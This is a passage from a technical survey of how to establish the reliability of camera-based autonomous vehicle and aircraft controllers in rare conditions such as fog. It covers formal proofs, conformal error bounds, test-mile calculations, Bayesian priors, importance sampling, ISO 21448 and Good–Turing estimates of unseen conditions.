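| Greyscale, Cai and colleagues | 2,669 | 3,463 | 3,868 |
| Greyscale, Akinwande and colleagues | 6,536 | 3,464 | 0 |
| Colour, Akinwande and colleagues | 4,677 | 3,498 | 1,825 |

The greyscale proof took 1,043 hours on a graphics processor. For the colour images, the program had so far reached almost none of the undecided cells, and Akinwande and colleagues estimate that finishing would take about 3,600 hours.

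The camera's distance estimate can change the outcome in only about 30 percent of the starting states, so the totals overstate the number of cells where it matters. By the benchmark's equations, the car slows at 2.53 m/s² without braking and at 7.93 m/s² under full braking. At those rates, it would crash despite full braking from the first moment in about 32 percent of the starting states, and would stop in time without any braking command in roughly another 39 percent. Most of the remaining states are in the proved region, so the result is still a real advance, but it concerns a few thousand cells.

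The colour version uses a generator with one extra input, the height of the sun, from 0 to 90 degrees. This is a clear improvement on the earlier generators, whose extra inputs had no physical meaning, because the proof now applies to a stated range of conditions, as an envelope does. The proof also allows the sun to jump to any height between images, so it covers lasting errors as well as brief ones. But fog isn't among the inputs, the training images come from a simulator, and no formal guarantee connects the generator to a real camera.

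A more accurate network can also be harder to verify. With ten hours of computing, Akinwande and colleagues verified 120 cells for a small network with an average distance error of 0.38 m. For a much larger network of a different design, with an error of 0.17 m, they verified 10 cells.

### Error bounds from recorded errors

Conformal prediction is a method for turning recorded errors into a bound that a new error will respect with a chosen probability. The tester collects n errors from cases in which the true answer is available, sorts them by size and takes the one at rank

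k = (n + 1)(1 − α), rounded up

where α is the accepted chance that a new error exceeds the bound. With 99 recorded errors and α = 0.1, the bound is the 90th smallest. The method makes no assumption about the shape of the distribution. It assumes only that the errors are exchangeable, meaning that the new one is as likely as any old one to take each place in the ranking. The new error then has 100 possible ranks, and in 90 of them it lies within the bound.

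A very small α requires a lot of data. With 99 errors and α = 0.001, the formula sets the bound at the 100th smallest error, which doesn't exist, so the bound is infinite. The tester would need at least 999 errors to get a finite bound.

A bound for single images is not enough for a whole drive. Thirty seconds at 20 images a second gives 600 chances to exceed the bound. The simplest way to keep the total risk below 10 percent is to allow each image a 1 in 6,000 chance of exceeding it. Setting a bound that strict takes at least 5,999 recorded errors. They should come from many separate drives, because successive images from one drive have similar errors and add little independent information.

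*KEPT* (Kim and Kim, 2026) applies conformal prediction to vehicles in tunnels. The system measures distances with a laser scanner instead of a camera, but smoke and fog cause it similar trouble. Kim and Kim calculate how much farther away a wall may appear than it really is, then add that margin to the mapped walls, with α set to 0.1. A single margin for all conditions was too small where the view was poor, and so large where it was clear that it closed off usable passages.

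In the lane-keeping example, a single error bound can be far too small for fog. Suppose 95 percent of the recorded errors come from clear weather, with a standard deviation of 0.1 m, and 5 percent from fog, with a standard deviation of 0.5 m. A bound of about 0.18 m covers 90 percent of all the errors, including 93 percent of those in clear weather but only 29 percent of those in fog. Covering 90 percent of the fog errors would require a bound of about 0.82 m.

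Kim and Kim therefore sort the recordings into four classes of severity by comparing the number of laser pulses that return with the number their map predicts. The system chooses a margin for each viewing direction while moving. In each class, the share of errors within the margin stayed near the target on recordings not used for calibration.

### Why the bound lapses in fog

Image generators and conformal prediction both get their bounds from images or measurements collected beforehand. Fog changes the errors, and the proof can't show whether the bounds still hold. A car 1.8 m wide in a lane 3.6 m wide has 0.9 m to spare on each side, so the lane-keeping proof works for any error up to 0.9 m. If fog denser than any in the recordings raises the largest error to 1.2 m, the proof guarantees only that the car stays within 1.2 m of the lane's centre, so the car could extend 0.3 m into the next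 lane.

Separate error bounds for light and dense fog help only if the system classifies the current fog correctly and the errors in each class still resemble those recorded. A camera pointing into headlights in moderate fog may produce much larger errors than those recorded in the same fog by day.

The controller's choice of route can also break the assumption. Kim and Kim point out that their guarantee applies to places drawn from the same population as the recordings, whereas the planner chooses its route using a map that contains errors. If the map wrongly shows a gap in a wall, the planner is more likely to go there. The vehicle could then encounter worse errors than those in the recordings, even if the fog is identical.

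A network can instead predict the size of its own error for each image. Valentin and colleagues trained a runway-landing network to do this, and its predictions matched the actual errors well on their runway images. But they expect such predictions to hold only for images like those the network already handles well, and they warn that on unfamiliar images the network may be badly wrong and still predict a small error.

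## How much testing would establish reliability in a condition that is known but rare?

A developer who can't trust error bounds from other conditions can measure the failure rate directly by operating the controller in fog and counting hours and failures, but this takes many hours.

### The rule of three

If a controller fails at a constant rate of λ per hour, and each hour is independent of the others, the probability of n hours without a failure is exp(−λn). After n failure-free hours, the 95 percent upper limit on the rate is the value at which such a clean record would have had only a 5 percent chance:

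exp(−λn) = 0.05, so λ = −ln(0.05)/n ≈ 3/n

Statisticians call this the rule of three. The road vehicle standard ISO 21448 uses the same formula to set how far a test vehicle must drive without hazardous behaviour, according to *Towards more efficient quantitative safety validation of residual risk* (2025).

Suppose dense fog fills 0.1 percent of operating hours, and the controller must fail less than once per 10,000 fog hours. To show this, the developer needs 30,000 fog hours without a failure. A fleet driving in all weathers would need 30 million hours to accumulate that much fog driving, which would take 100 cars running day and night about 34 years. If the fleet stopped after 30,000 total hours, it would have driven in fog for about 30 hours. Having no failures in that time would only rule out failure rates above one per 10 fog hours.

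Even a good controller may fail the ISO test, because a single hazardous event before the end of the distance is enough to fail it. A controller with half the allowed failure rate has only a 22 percent chance of completing 30,000 fog hours without a failure, and one with a tenth of the allowed rate has a 74 percent chance. The developer could plan from the start to tolerate one failure, but the test would then take about 47,000 fog hours.

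Testing in foggy places greatly reduces the driving needed. On a coast where dense fog fills 2 percent of the hours, the 30 million hours fall to 1.5 million. But sea fog on a quiet coastal road may be a poor substitute for fog on a busy motorway. The hours also aren't independent, although the rule of three assumes they are. A thousand cars in one fog bank collect a thousand fog hours in an hour, but they all meet the same density and light.

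The count of test hours also restarts when the software changes. *Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* (2021) requires that test evidence come from the same version of the software that the claim concerns. A developer who retrains the network after a failure in fog therefore can't simply add the old hours to the new ones.

Counting failures is harder than counting hours. *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* (Salako and Muhammad, 2026) considers a safety monitor that can override a car's planned manoeuvre. If the monitor brakes and nothing happens, braking may not have been necessary, so engineers have to reconstruct from the log what the car would have done otherwise. The same problem arises whenever a test driver takes over in fog. Salako and Muhammad also show that when a log records failures without their type, such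 as a false alarm or a missed danger, even an assessor who tries to use it cautiously can make dangerously optimistic claims. By the same reasoning, a log without visibility readings is nearly useless for a claim about fog, because nobody can tell which hours were driven in fog.

### Miles for cars, hours for flight software

The best-known calculation of this kind is in *Driving to Safety*, a report by Kalra and Paddock for the US research organisation RAND. It calculates how far self-driving cars would have to travel to show that they are as safe as human drivers. In 2013, human drivers in the United States caused 1.09 deaths, 77 reported injuries and 190 reported crashes per 100 million miles. All the figures below are for 95 percent confidence.

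| What the test should show | Deaths | Reported injuries | Reported crashes |
|---|---|---|---|
| A rate no higher than the human one, if the test has no such event | 275 million miles | 3.9 million | 1.6 million |
| The car's own rate, to within 20 percent | 8.8 billion | 125 million | 51 million |
| A rate 20 percent below the human one, with an 80 percent chance of detecting the difference | 11 billion | 161 million | 65 million |

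The first row applies the rule of three to miles instead of hours. A fleet of 100 cars averaging 25 miles per hour around the clock would take 12.5 years to drive 275 million miles, and about 500 years to drive 11 billion. Kalra and Paddock conclude that test driving alone can't demonstrate safety with respect to deaths before the cars go on sale.

Their fleet of 100 was larger than any they knew of. At the same pace, 2,500 cars would drive the first row's 275 million miles in six months. But getting the same evidence for dense fog alone, at 0.1 percent of miles, would take those cars about 500 years. As fleets grow, developers may therefore learn how safe their cars are on average long before they learn how safe they are in fog.

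In *Challenges and Approaches to Realizing Autonomous Vehicle Safety and Mobility Benefits*, testimony to a US House committee, Kalra (2017) recommended starting with small pilot projects in constrained, lower-risk settings and allowing more vehicles once those in use had shown they were safe. A developer could collect fog hours this way by driving slowly in fog at first, but those hours would support a claim only about low speeds.

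Aircraft requirements can be stricter still. In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, Butler and Finelli of NASA describe a typical requirement for conventional flight software as no more than a 1 in a billion chance of failure during a 10-hour mission. Such a system would fail on average once in 10 billion hours, which is more than a million years of continuous running for a single copy. With 10,000 copies running at once, the first failure would take an average of 114 years to appear.

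They also examined two ways to shorten the test. One is to fix each bug as it appears, plot the falling failure rate and extrapolate. In one experimental program, the failure probability per input fell from 0.98 to 0.0008 as testers removed six bugs. A line fitted to these points reached the required level at the 23rd bug, but finding that bug would take about 340,000 years at ten inputs a second. Extrapolation is even less safe for a neural network, because retraining adjusts the whole network, whereas removing a bug usually leaves the rest of a program unchanged. Training on fog, for example, made the drone and street-scene detectors worse in clear air.

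The other way is redundancy, in which three separately written programs vote on each output, so the system fails only if at least two are wrong together. If each program fails once in 100,000 hours and they fail independently, a joint failure should occur about three times in 10 billion hours. Butler and Finelli point out that nobody could confirm the independence by testing. If joint failures happened once in 10 million hours, a century of testing would probably show none. They cite an experiment in which Knight and Leveson ran 27 versions of a program on a million inputs and found far more joint failures than independence would predict. Two networks could likewise fail together in fog, because the same fog degrades the images both receive.

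According to Butler and Finelli, the only options are to lower the requirement to a level that tests can reach or to give up on measuring reliability by experiment. In *The Problems of Assessing Software Reliability*, Littlewood likewise finds that the reliability levels anyone can justify scientifically are relatively modest.

Durand and colleagues at Xwing took the first option when they designed their runway detector. They allow it to miss the runway in 1 of 10,000 approaches because other equipment checks its output. Showing this by the rule of three takes 30,000 approaches. Xwing's cargo airline flew more than 400 flights a week at the time, so it could have completed them in about a year and a half. If 2 percent of approaches were in fog, 30,000 foggy ones would have taken over 70 years. The lower requirement is also sound only if the other equipment keeps working when the camera doesn't.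 Satellite navigation would keep working in fog, but a second camera might not.

### Starting from what the developer already knows

The rule of three doesn't account for what is known about a controller before the test. In practice, a developer has some knowledge from design reviews, simulations and experience with earlier systems. Bayesian methods express this knowledge as a probability distribution over possible failure rates, called the prior, and update it with the test results.

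Choosing a complete prior is risky when failures are rare, because the data may be too few to correct a bad choice. Zhao, Salako and colleagues (2020), in *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing*, ask the assessor for much less. The assessor states a confidence θ that the failure rate is no higher than the engineering goal g, the level the designers aimed for, which is stricter than the rate r that the test must demonstrate. Of all the priors that fit this statement, the method then uses the one that gives the least favourable answer. After a test without failures, that prior puts probability θ on a rate of exactly g and the rest on a rate just above r. The test length for a final confidence c is then approximately:

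n = ln[c(1 − θ) / ((1 − c)θ)] / (r − g)

Zhao and colleagues applied this to the RAND figure for deaths, setting a goal that the car be 100 times safer than human drivers. An assessor who is 90 percent confident before testing that the car meets the goal needs 69 million miles without a death, instead of 275 million. An assessor who is only 10 percent confident needs 476 million.

The same formula works for fog. Suppose the designers aimed for one failure per million fog hours, and the test must show fewer than one per 10,000:

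| Confidence before the test that the goal is met | Failure-free fog hours needed for 95 percent confidence |
|---|---|
| 10 percent | 52,000 |
| 50 percent | 30,000 |
| 90 percent | 7,500 |
| 95 percent | 0 |

In the last row, an assessor who is already 95 percent sure needs no test, so the evidence behind that prior has to be as good as the test hours it replaces. Zhao and colleagues suggest basing the prior on the fraction of similarly built and verified past systems that turned out, after long use, to be free of dangerous faults. They expect the strongest support to come from simple safety subsystems without machine learning, such as one that brings the car to a stop, because engineers can verify these by conventional methods.

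A camera network in fog has hardly any such record. A detector's score in synthetic fog wouldn't justify 90 percent confidence either, because these scores have been poor predictors of results in real fog. A separate device that measures visibility and limits the car's speed would be a better basis for that confidence, if engineers can show that it rarely fails and that it measures fog where the car is going.

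The method also requires much more testing once a failure occurs. After 43 deaths, demonstrating a fatality rate 20 percent below that of human drivers would take 79 billion miles by this method, against about 5 billion by RAND's. Once deaths have occurred, the least favourable prior is one under which a car that met its goal would almost never fail, so each death is strong evidence that the car missed its goal. Zhao and colleagues defend the difference on grounds of public safety. Their method also cannot support any claim stricter than the goal, however long the test.

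Evidence can carry over from one environment to another, but the further testing needed rises steeply with doubt about whether the second is more dangerous. If a car has driven 69 million miles in one city without a death and the assessor is certain that a second city is no more dangerous, the car needs no further miles. At 99 percent certainty it needs another 19 million, and at 80 percent it needs 170 million, more than the first city required. The first city's figure relied on 90 percent prior confidence, whereas the second's relies only on the weaker belief that the city is no more dangerous. A developer could try this argument for moving from fog in one region to fog in another, but it wouldn't work for moving from clear weather to fog, because fog is clearly worse for a camera.

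### Drawing dangerous cases more often

A simulator can produce fog on demand, but plain sampling is still slow for very rare failures. If each run fails with probability P, the estimate of P from N runs has a relative error of about 1/√(NP). An error of 10 percent requires NP = 100, or 100 observed failures. For a one-in-a-million failure, that means 100 million runs, which would take more than three years at one run per second. Three million failure-free runs would show that P is below one in a million, but not how far below.

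Importance sampling reduces the amount of testing needed by drawing dangerous conditions more often than they occur in operation, then weighting the failures to correct for this. If a condition x occurs with probability p(x) in operation and the simulator draws it with probability q(x), each failure in that condition counts as p(x)/q(x) failures.

For example, suppose that dense fog is present for 0.1 percent of operation, and that the controller fails in 1 of 1,000 foggy runs and never in clear air. The true failure probability is one in a million. If the tester makes half of all runs foggy, each failure in fog has a weight of 0.001/0.5 = 0.002. About 1 run in 2,000 fails, so 200,000 runs produce the 100 failures needed for a 10 percent error. Plain sampling would need 500 times as many runs. The tester could reduce the number further by sampling the densest fog, or fog with a stopped vehicle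 in it, even more often.

The saving depends on correctly guessing which conditions cause failures. Suppose the tester expects failures in fog and makes 99 percent of 100,000 runs foggy, leaving 1,000 in clear air. If the controller also fails in 1 of 100,000 clear runs, perhaps because of the vehicle's shadow, there is a 99 percent chance that those 1,000 runs will show no failure. The tester would then report a failure rate of about one in a million, apparently accurate to within 10 percent, when the true rate is about eleven times that.

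Salako and Muhammad note that importance sampling and similar methods typically need complete priors, detailed records or validated simulation models. Dirt on the lens is a problem for these methods because weather records don't give its probability distribution, p(x).

### Searching for failures

Adaptive stress testing searches for failures by having a learning program choose the disturbances, such as gusts of wind or image noise, at each step of a simulated run. The program's score rises when the run ends in a failure, or close to one, and falls with each improbable disturbance, so over many runs it learns to produce the most likely failures it can find. Durand and colleagues point out that the method only suits systems that make a sequence of decisions, and that no one had extended it to models that process single images.

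*Discovering Closed-Loop Failures of Vision-Based Controllers via Reachability Analysis* (2022) describes another search method, which computes every starting position from which a simulated taxiing aircraft would leave the runway. It then compares these with the positions from which the aircraft would leave even if the controller knew its true position. The additional failures are due to the camera and network, and many of them began near the runway's edges. In one run, the network mistook another runway marking for the centreline and steered the aircraft off the runway. With an artificial patch over the marking, the aircraft stayed on the runway.

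A developer can act on a finding like this at once by adding images of that marking to the training data. But the finding doesn't include a probability, which would depend on how often aircraft taxi past such a marking from a similar position and in similar light.

The likelihood of the worst sequence that a search finds is a poor substitute for the overall probability of failure. Suppose the search finds a failure that takes ten gusts in a row, each with a probability of 1 in 10. That exact sequence has a probability of 1 in 10 billion, but if a million similar sequences also end in failure, the total is 1 in 10,000. The tester also can't apply the rule of three when a search finds no failures, because the search didn't draw its runs at random.

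### An estimate for a runway detector

Durand and colleagues went beyond searching and estimated a failure probability for their runway detector. They used a method from *Bayesian Safety Validation for Failure Probability Estimation of Black-Box Systems* (2023), which works in rounds:

1. Run the detector on simulated images from a few aircraft positions and record whether it finds the runway.
2. Fit a simple statistical model that predicts the probability of a miss at every other position.
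3. Use this model to choose the positions for the next round, many of them near the boundary between success and failure.
4. After the last round, estimate the overall probability from the simple model by importance sampling, with an assumed distribution of positions.

After 33 rounds, the estimated probability was 0.0058, or 58 times the permitted 1 in 10,000. Plain sampling would have taken about 17,000 runs to estimate it to within 10 percent. Durand and colleagues stopped early to illustrate what a developer might do after a bad result. One remedy was to switch the detector on only within 2 nautical miles (3.7 km) of the runway, where it would meet the requirement.

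The example varied only the distance to the runway and the angle of descent, so it provides no evidence about fog. Its estimate is the chance of a miss at one randomly drawn position, but an aircraft passes through many positions on each approach. To relate the estimate to a requirement per approach, testers would also have to establish how misses cluster and what the tracking software does with them.

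The assumed distribution of positions has a large effect on the estimate. Durand and colleagues drew distances between 0 and 4 nautical miles from a bell curve centred on the runway, with a standard deviation of 1.5 nautical miles. The paper that introduced the method used the same range with a standard deviation of 1. About 18 percent of positions lie beyond 2 nautical miles under the first assumption and 4.5 percent under the second. If the detector missed the runway equally often everywhere beyond 2 nautical miles and never closer, the choice of standard deviation would change the estimate by a factor of four. *Bayesian Safety Validation* suggests learning the distributions from flight records.

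Step 2 also reintroduces interpolation, because the simple model assumes that the detector behaves similarly at neighbouring positions. That assumption may be reasonable for distance, but a local fault, such as TaxiNet's failure at a runway intersection, could lie between the sampled positions and be left out of the estimate.

### What more simulation can't correct

More simulated runs reduce only the sampling error and don't reveal wrong assumptions about how often fog occurs or how often the controller fails in it. In the importance-sampling example, 200,000 runs give a failure probability of one in a million, to within 10 percent. If dense fog actually fills 0.3 percent of operation instead of the assumed 0.1 percent, the true probability is three times higher. If the controller also fails in 1 of 100 encounters with real fog instead of the assumed 1 of 1,000, the probability rises by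 another factor of ten, to about one in 33,000.

Frequencies of combined conditions are especially easy to get wrong because the conditions may be related. Fog causes crashes, which leave stopped vehicles in the lane, so a tester can't work out how often the two occur together by multiplying the share of foggy hours by the share of hours with a stopped vehicle in the lane. If stopped vehicles are ten times as common in fog as they are overall, the calculated frequency is ten times too low.

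Generative world models make rare scenes much easier to produce. These neural networks learn from recorded drives to generate the next camera images from the previous ones and the vehicle's commands, so a developer can use one to add fog to a clear recording and let the controller drive through the result. Both sources of error remain, however. The network learned what fog looks like from recordings that probably contained little of it, and a thousand generated fog scenes don't show how often each would occur in real driving. Importance sampling also requires q(x), the probability that the generator produces a given scene, which is hard to calculate when the instruction is a sentence such as "dense fog at dusk".

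Testers therefore have to check the simulated failure rate in real fog, where the rule of three applies again. Confirming a rate below 1 in 1,000 encounters takes 3,000 real encounters without a failure. Testers can stage these with a dummy car on a closed track, and at 20 approaches each foggy morning they would need 150 mornings. Approaches on the same morning share the same fog, so they are weaker evidence than independent encounters, but they are still far easier to get than 30 million hours of ordinary driving.

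*On the Need for a Statistical Foundation in Scenario-Based Testing* (2025) develops this method of counting failures per scenario instead of per mile, and finds that neither method always gives the better test. Staged tests measure how often the car fails when it meets a stopped vehicle in fog. To convert that into a failure rate per hour, the developer also needs to know how often such encounters happen on real roads.

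## What can be said about conditions that nobody listed?

A staged test with a dummy car in fog measures only a danger that somebody already thought of. Importance sampling has the same limit, because a simulator can only draw conditions its programmers put into it. Real roads and runways also produce conditions that nobody thought of, and a reliability claim has to allow for them.

### Limits, combinations and missing factors

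A developer's list can miss a real condition because it includes the relevant quantity but covers too narrow a range of values. For example, the drops that froze onto the aircraft at Roselawn were larger than the maximum diameter listed in the icing rules. Measurements of the quantity can reveal such a gap.

The condition may instead be an untested combination of listed factors. Koopman, in *Edge Cases and the Long Tail of Safety*, gives the example of a person, a pole and a stop sign. Any decent training set contains all three. If the pole is fixed in the ground and a pedestrian is resting a hand on it, the car should stop, let the pedestrian cross and drive on. If a construction worker is holding the pole, the car has to wait until the worker turns the sign around to "slow". The developer can at least count missing combinations, because every factor in them is on the list.

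The hardest case is a factor missing from the list. Koopman's team found that an early perception system had trouble detecting people in bright yellow clothing, apparently because its training images included neither rain nor construction zones. Few developers would think to include clothing colour in an ODD. *System Theoretic View on Uncertainties* (2023) calls this ontological uncertainty and separates it from inaccurate knowledge of a factor that the model does include, because the two need different remedies. Developers can learn more about fog by measuring it more, but clothing colour will still be missing from the list, and the coverage figure can still reach 100 percent.

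### The four areas of ISO 21448

The road vehicle standard ISO 21448 covers systems that behave dangerously even though no part is broken. ISO (2022) uses the term "triggering condition" for the circumstance that sets off the danger, such as fog in front of an intact camera. Dead pixels are a hardware fault, so the ISO 26262 series covers them instead.

ISO 21448 sorts scenarios by whether the developer knows about them and whether they make the system behave hazardously:

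| | Not hazardous | Hazardous |
|---|---|---|
| Known | Area 1 | Area 2 |
| Unknown | Area 4 | Area 3 |

For a scenario in area 2, the developer changes the system or restricts its use, for example by forbidding it in dense fog. Test drives and searches move scenarios out of area 3 by making them known. Nobody can tell when area 3 is empty, so the standard calls for evidence that the likelihood of meeting an unknown hazardous scenario is "sufficiently small", as quoted in *Is Scenario Generation Ready for SOTIF?* (2023). According to the same review, the standard suggests 16 methods for evaluating the remaining risk but gives no figures for the number or probability of hazardous scenarios. The developer has to choose the acceptable level of risk. One example in a draft of the standard, ISO (2021), is to derive an accident rate per kilometre from traffic statistics.

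The number of known hazards is a poor measure of progress. *Statistical Modelling of Driving Scenarios in Road Traffic using Fleet Data* (2024) points out that the size of an area represents the number of scenarios in it, not their risk. Suppose area 3, the unknown hazardous scenarios, holds 1,000 scenarios. One occurs once in 10,000 hours, and each of the other 999 occurs once in a billion hours. Finding and fixing all 999 would remove 99.9 percent of the unknown scenarios but only 1 percent of the risk. For this reason, ISO 21448 calls for statistical testing of unknown scenarios, and the 2022 edition added a clause on monitoring for new problems once customers have the vehicles.

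### Counting the conditions seen only once

A statistical method from wartime codebreaking estimates how often new conditions will turn up. German naval operators chose three-letter sequences from a book as part of the key for their Enigma machines. Alan Turing wanted to know how likely an operator was to have chosen a sequence already seen in earlier messages. His colleague I. J. Good published the analysis in 1953, as McAllester and Schapire recount in *On the Convergence Rate of Good-Turing Estimators*.

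The missing mass is the total probability of all conditions that have not yet appeared in testing. The Good–Turing estimate of it is:

missing mass ≈ f₁/n

Here n is the number of observations and f₁ is the number of conditions seen exactly once. *On the Impossibility of Learning the Missing Mass* (Mossel and Ohannessian, 2019) explains why this works. If we set aside one observation and its condition appears nowhere else in the log, that condition would have been new to us. Repeating this for every observation gives f₁ new conditions out of n observations.

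Suppose a fleet logs 10,000 one-hour observations and files each hour under one condition. Most conditions appear many times, but 20 appear only once. The estimated chance of seeing a new condition in the next hour is then 20/10,000, or about 0.2 percent, so about one new condition would be expected in another 500 hours.

An estimate from only 20 conditions could be off by chance. McAllester and Schapire proved that, with probability at least 1 − δ,

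missing mass ≤ f₁/n + (2√2 + √3) · √(ln(3/δ)/n)

The constants come from three sources of chance variation, each of which gets a third of the allowed error δ. Unseen conditions with a probability above 1/n contribute √3, rarer unseen conditions contribute √2, and the count of one-off conditions contributes another √2. For 95 percent confidence and 10,000 observations, the margin is their sum, about 4.56, times the square root of ln(60)/10,000, or about 9.2 percentage points. The developer could claim only that the missing mass is below 9.4 percent, nearly fifty times the estimate. Reducing the margin to 0.2 points would take about 21 million hours.

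McAllester and Ortiz later proved a tighter inequality, which *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (2023) restates. Using it in the same calculation halves the margin to about 4.6 points. Both bounds are wide because they hold for every distribution of conditions.

A developer can get a much tighter limit from the same log by deciding in advance to split it. The developer closes the list of conditions after the first 5,000 hours and counts how many of the remaining 5,000 hours include a condition that isn't on it. If 15 do, the estimated rate is 0.3 percent, and the true rate is below about 0.46 percent with 95 percent confidence. The missing mass can only shrink as the log grows, so this limit also holds after all 10,000 hours.

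All these figures concern new conditions, only some of which will make the controller fail. If one in ten does, a missing mass of 0.2 percent means one failure from a new condition per 5,000 hours. The rule of three gives a better upper limit on the failure rate itself, about 0.03 percent per hour after 10,000 failure-free hours, and it needs no list of conditions. The Good–Turing estimate helps in deciding whether to keep searching for new conditions or treat the list as nearly complete.

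### Independent hours, a stable world and an agreed way of counting

The Good–Turing estimate requires independent observations, but conditions on a road tend to last. Suppose every unusual condition persists for three hours and the fleet logs one observation each hour. Each condition then appears at least three times, so f₁ and the estimate are both zero even though new conditions keep arriving. Counting one observation per drive or per spell of weather reduces this problem but leaves far fewer observations.

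Estimates based on past experience also depend on the software and operating environment staying the same. In a mailing-list post in *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, Koopman (2025) lists changes to either among the things that could invalidate earlier experience. A log from one summer can't provide an estimate for the following winter. A software update doesn't change how often each condition occurs, but it can change which conditions are dangerous.

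The estimated missing mass depends most on what counts as one condition. If the log has only two entries, "motorway" and "other road", the list is complete within a day. *Coverage Metrics for a Scenario Database* (2024) uses almost the same pair of categories to show how easily coverage can reach 100 percent. If the log records the exact visibility, sun angle and position, no two hours are alike, and the estimate is 100 percent.

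In *Blind-Spot Mass*, Pal, Bhattacharya and Singh (2026) divided 1,533 short recordings from body-worn motion sensors by activity, which gave 14 conditions. Adding sensor tilt gave 44, and adding movement intensity gave 78. Each finer division left a larger share of the probability in conditions with few recordings, and a still finer one left about 95 percent in conditions with fewer than five. Pal and colleagues calculated these shares from the observed frequencies, which assign zero probability to any condition that never appeared. The 95 percent therefore shows how thinly the data cover conditions already seen, and can't serve as an estimate of the probability of unseen conditions (the missing mass).

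A developer should fix the counting rule before the driving starts, with categories fine enough to separate conditions that affect the controller differently. But nobody can write a rule that includes a factor they don't know about. If the log of a taxiing aircraft has no category for shadows, an hour with the aircraft's own shadow in view is recorded as another clear afternoon, and f₁ doesn't rise. The estimate can cover unusual conditions that a person notices in the recording, such as a fallen tree, but not those that look ordinary to a person and cause errors in the network.

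### When fixing each surprise barely helps

When a surprise turns up, developers usually fix it and keep driving. Koopman (2018), in *Software Risk and Autonomy*, a talk at a NASA workshop, shows that this can achieve little. He imagines two worlds. In both, a car meets an unsafe surprise once per million miles, and the developer drives a billion test miles and fixes every surprise that turns up.

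| | 100 kinds of surprise | 100,000 kinds of surprise |
|---|---|---|
| How often each kind occurs | Once per 100 million miles | Once per 100 billion miles |
| Surprises during the test | About 1,000 | About 1,000 |
| Kinds seen | All 100, about 10 times each | About 1,000, or 1 percent |
| Distance between surprises after the fixes | Practically none left | 1.01 million miles |

In the second world, a thousand successful fixes increase the average distance between surprises by 1 percent. Statisticians call such a distribution heavy-tailed because very many rare events together make up a large share of the total.

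The same problem affects attempts to show that a set of recordings is complete. *Assessing the Completeness of Traffic Scenario Categories for Automated Highway Driving Functions* (2025) calculates how many scenarios a developer must record to have seen every category above a chosen frequency. If there are 100 categories and each turns up once in 10,000 scenarios, about 76,000 recordings give 95 percent confidence that all of them have been seen. But in Koopman's second world every kind of surprise is far rarer than any practical threshold, so a data set could pass this check and contain almost no surprises. *Positive Trust Balance for Self-Driving Car Deployment* (2020) describes the consequence for ISO 21448. With a heavy tail, it may cost too much to find enough of the unknown hazardous scenarios, even if the car handles all the known ones well.

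Koopman's example assumes that each fix removes only one kind of surprise. A fix might also help with related kinds. For example, training on yellow raincoats might improve the detection of yellow work vests. Suppose the 100,000 kinds fall into 1,000 families of 100, and fixing any member fixes the whole family. Each family then produces one surprise per billion miles on average, so a billion-mile test would miss about 37 percent of the families, and the average distance between surprises would rise to 2.7 million miles. This is much better than the 1.01 million miles without shared fixes, but still modest for a billion miles of driving. Koopman also warns that retraining may not fix the fault it targets.

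It is still uncertain how heavy the tail is. Koopman's numbers are illustrative, and his next slide has a question mark after "Heavy Tail Distribution". In a later essay he is more pessimistic about solving the problem in the foreseeable future, but he still writes only that the tail "might be" too heavy.

### The same test record in two different worlds

A developer can't always tell from the log which of Koopman's two worlds a car is in. In either world, the car meets about ten surprises in its first 10 million miles. The chance that all ten are different is 63 percent if there are 100 kinds of surprise, and nearly 100 percent if there are 100,000. Both logs may therefore contain ten surprises, each seen once, yet continued testing and fixing will remove almost all surprises in the world with 100 kinds and leave the car in the other world nearly as dangerous as before.

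The two logs look alike until surprises begin to repeat. After a billion miles, a log from the first world contains each kind of surprise about ten times, while a log from the second contains about 990 kinds that have occurred only once. For the second log, the Good–Turing estimate predicts about 990 new surprises in the next billion miles, or one per 1.01 million miles, which agrees with Koopman's figure.

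More driving doesn't always show how likely unseen conditions are. Mossel and Ohannessian describe two worlds in which one condition is present almost all the time. In a given hour, all other conditions together have a probability of 1/n² in one world and 1/(100n²) in the other, where n is the number of hours logged. For 10,000 hours, these are 1 in 100 million and 1 in 10 billion. In either world, the log has at least a 99.99 percent chance of containing only the common condition, in which case the Good–Turing estimate of the probability of unseen conditions is zero. If every unseen condition caused a failure, only the second world would meet an aircraft requirement of at most one failure in a billion hours.

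Mossel and Ohannessian also proved that for any method of estimating the missing mass, there is some distribution on which its percentage error doesn't shrink reliably towards zero, however long the log becomes. The Good–Turing estimate does succeed for many heavy-tailed distributions, because the log keeps gaining conditions seen only once. The risk from unlisted conditions is therefore easier to estimate when the distribution is heavy-tailed, though harder to reduce. For other distributions, a developer needs an assumption about the distribution's shape, and the test record alone can't justify one.

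### Listing effects instead of causes

A developer might specify how much the image can degrade instead of listing causes. The network receives only pixel values, so a cause affects it only by changing the image. Smoke, dust, steam and road spray all scatter light and make distant objects fade much as fog does. A developer who never considered smoke from a burning field beside a motorway could still have shown that the car stops in time whenever at least 20 percent of the contrast remains at 54 m. If the smoke leaves that much contrast and degrades the image in no other way, the earlier stopping calculation for 81 km/h still applies.

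The list of effects could be short: lost contrast, noise, blur and occlusion (something blocking part of the view). All four are measurable, so a developer could set a limit for each and build an envelope argument on them, as aircraft makers do with wind. Five levels per effect give 5⁴ = 625 combinations. A simulator that takes a second per image could apply them all to one scene in about ten minutes, compared with 113 days for the ten runway conditions considered earlier. Corruption tests already apply effects in this way, regardless of what might cause them on a real road. Koopman's talk shows a network's response to artificial blur and reports that defocus and haze are "similarly a significant issue".

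The developer would have to limit how much of any relevant object can disappear, and for how long, rather than only how much of the whole image. In an image from a camera with a focal length of 2,000 pixels, a pedestrian 1.7 m tall and 0.5 m wide at a distance of 50 m is 68 pixels high and 20 wide. That is less than 0.1 percent of an image of 1,920 by 1,080 pixels, so a 1 percent limit on occlusion of the whole image would still allow a splash of mud to hide the pedestrian completely.

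### Reflections and false edges

The argument from effects works best for causes that remove information from the image. Other causes add something that looks real. A wet road can reflect a row of lamps, and a strip of tar can resemble a lane marking. The images with the shadow that disturbed TaxiNet would have passed any limit on contrast, noise, blur or occlusion. One of Koopman's examples of a scene that might confuse a car, a student wearing a T-shirt with a stop sign printed on it, would also pass.

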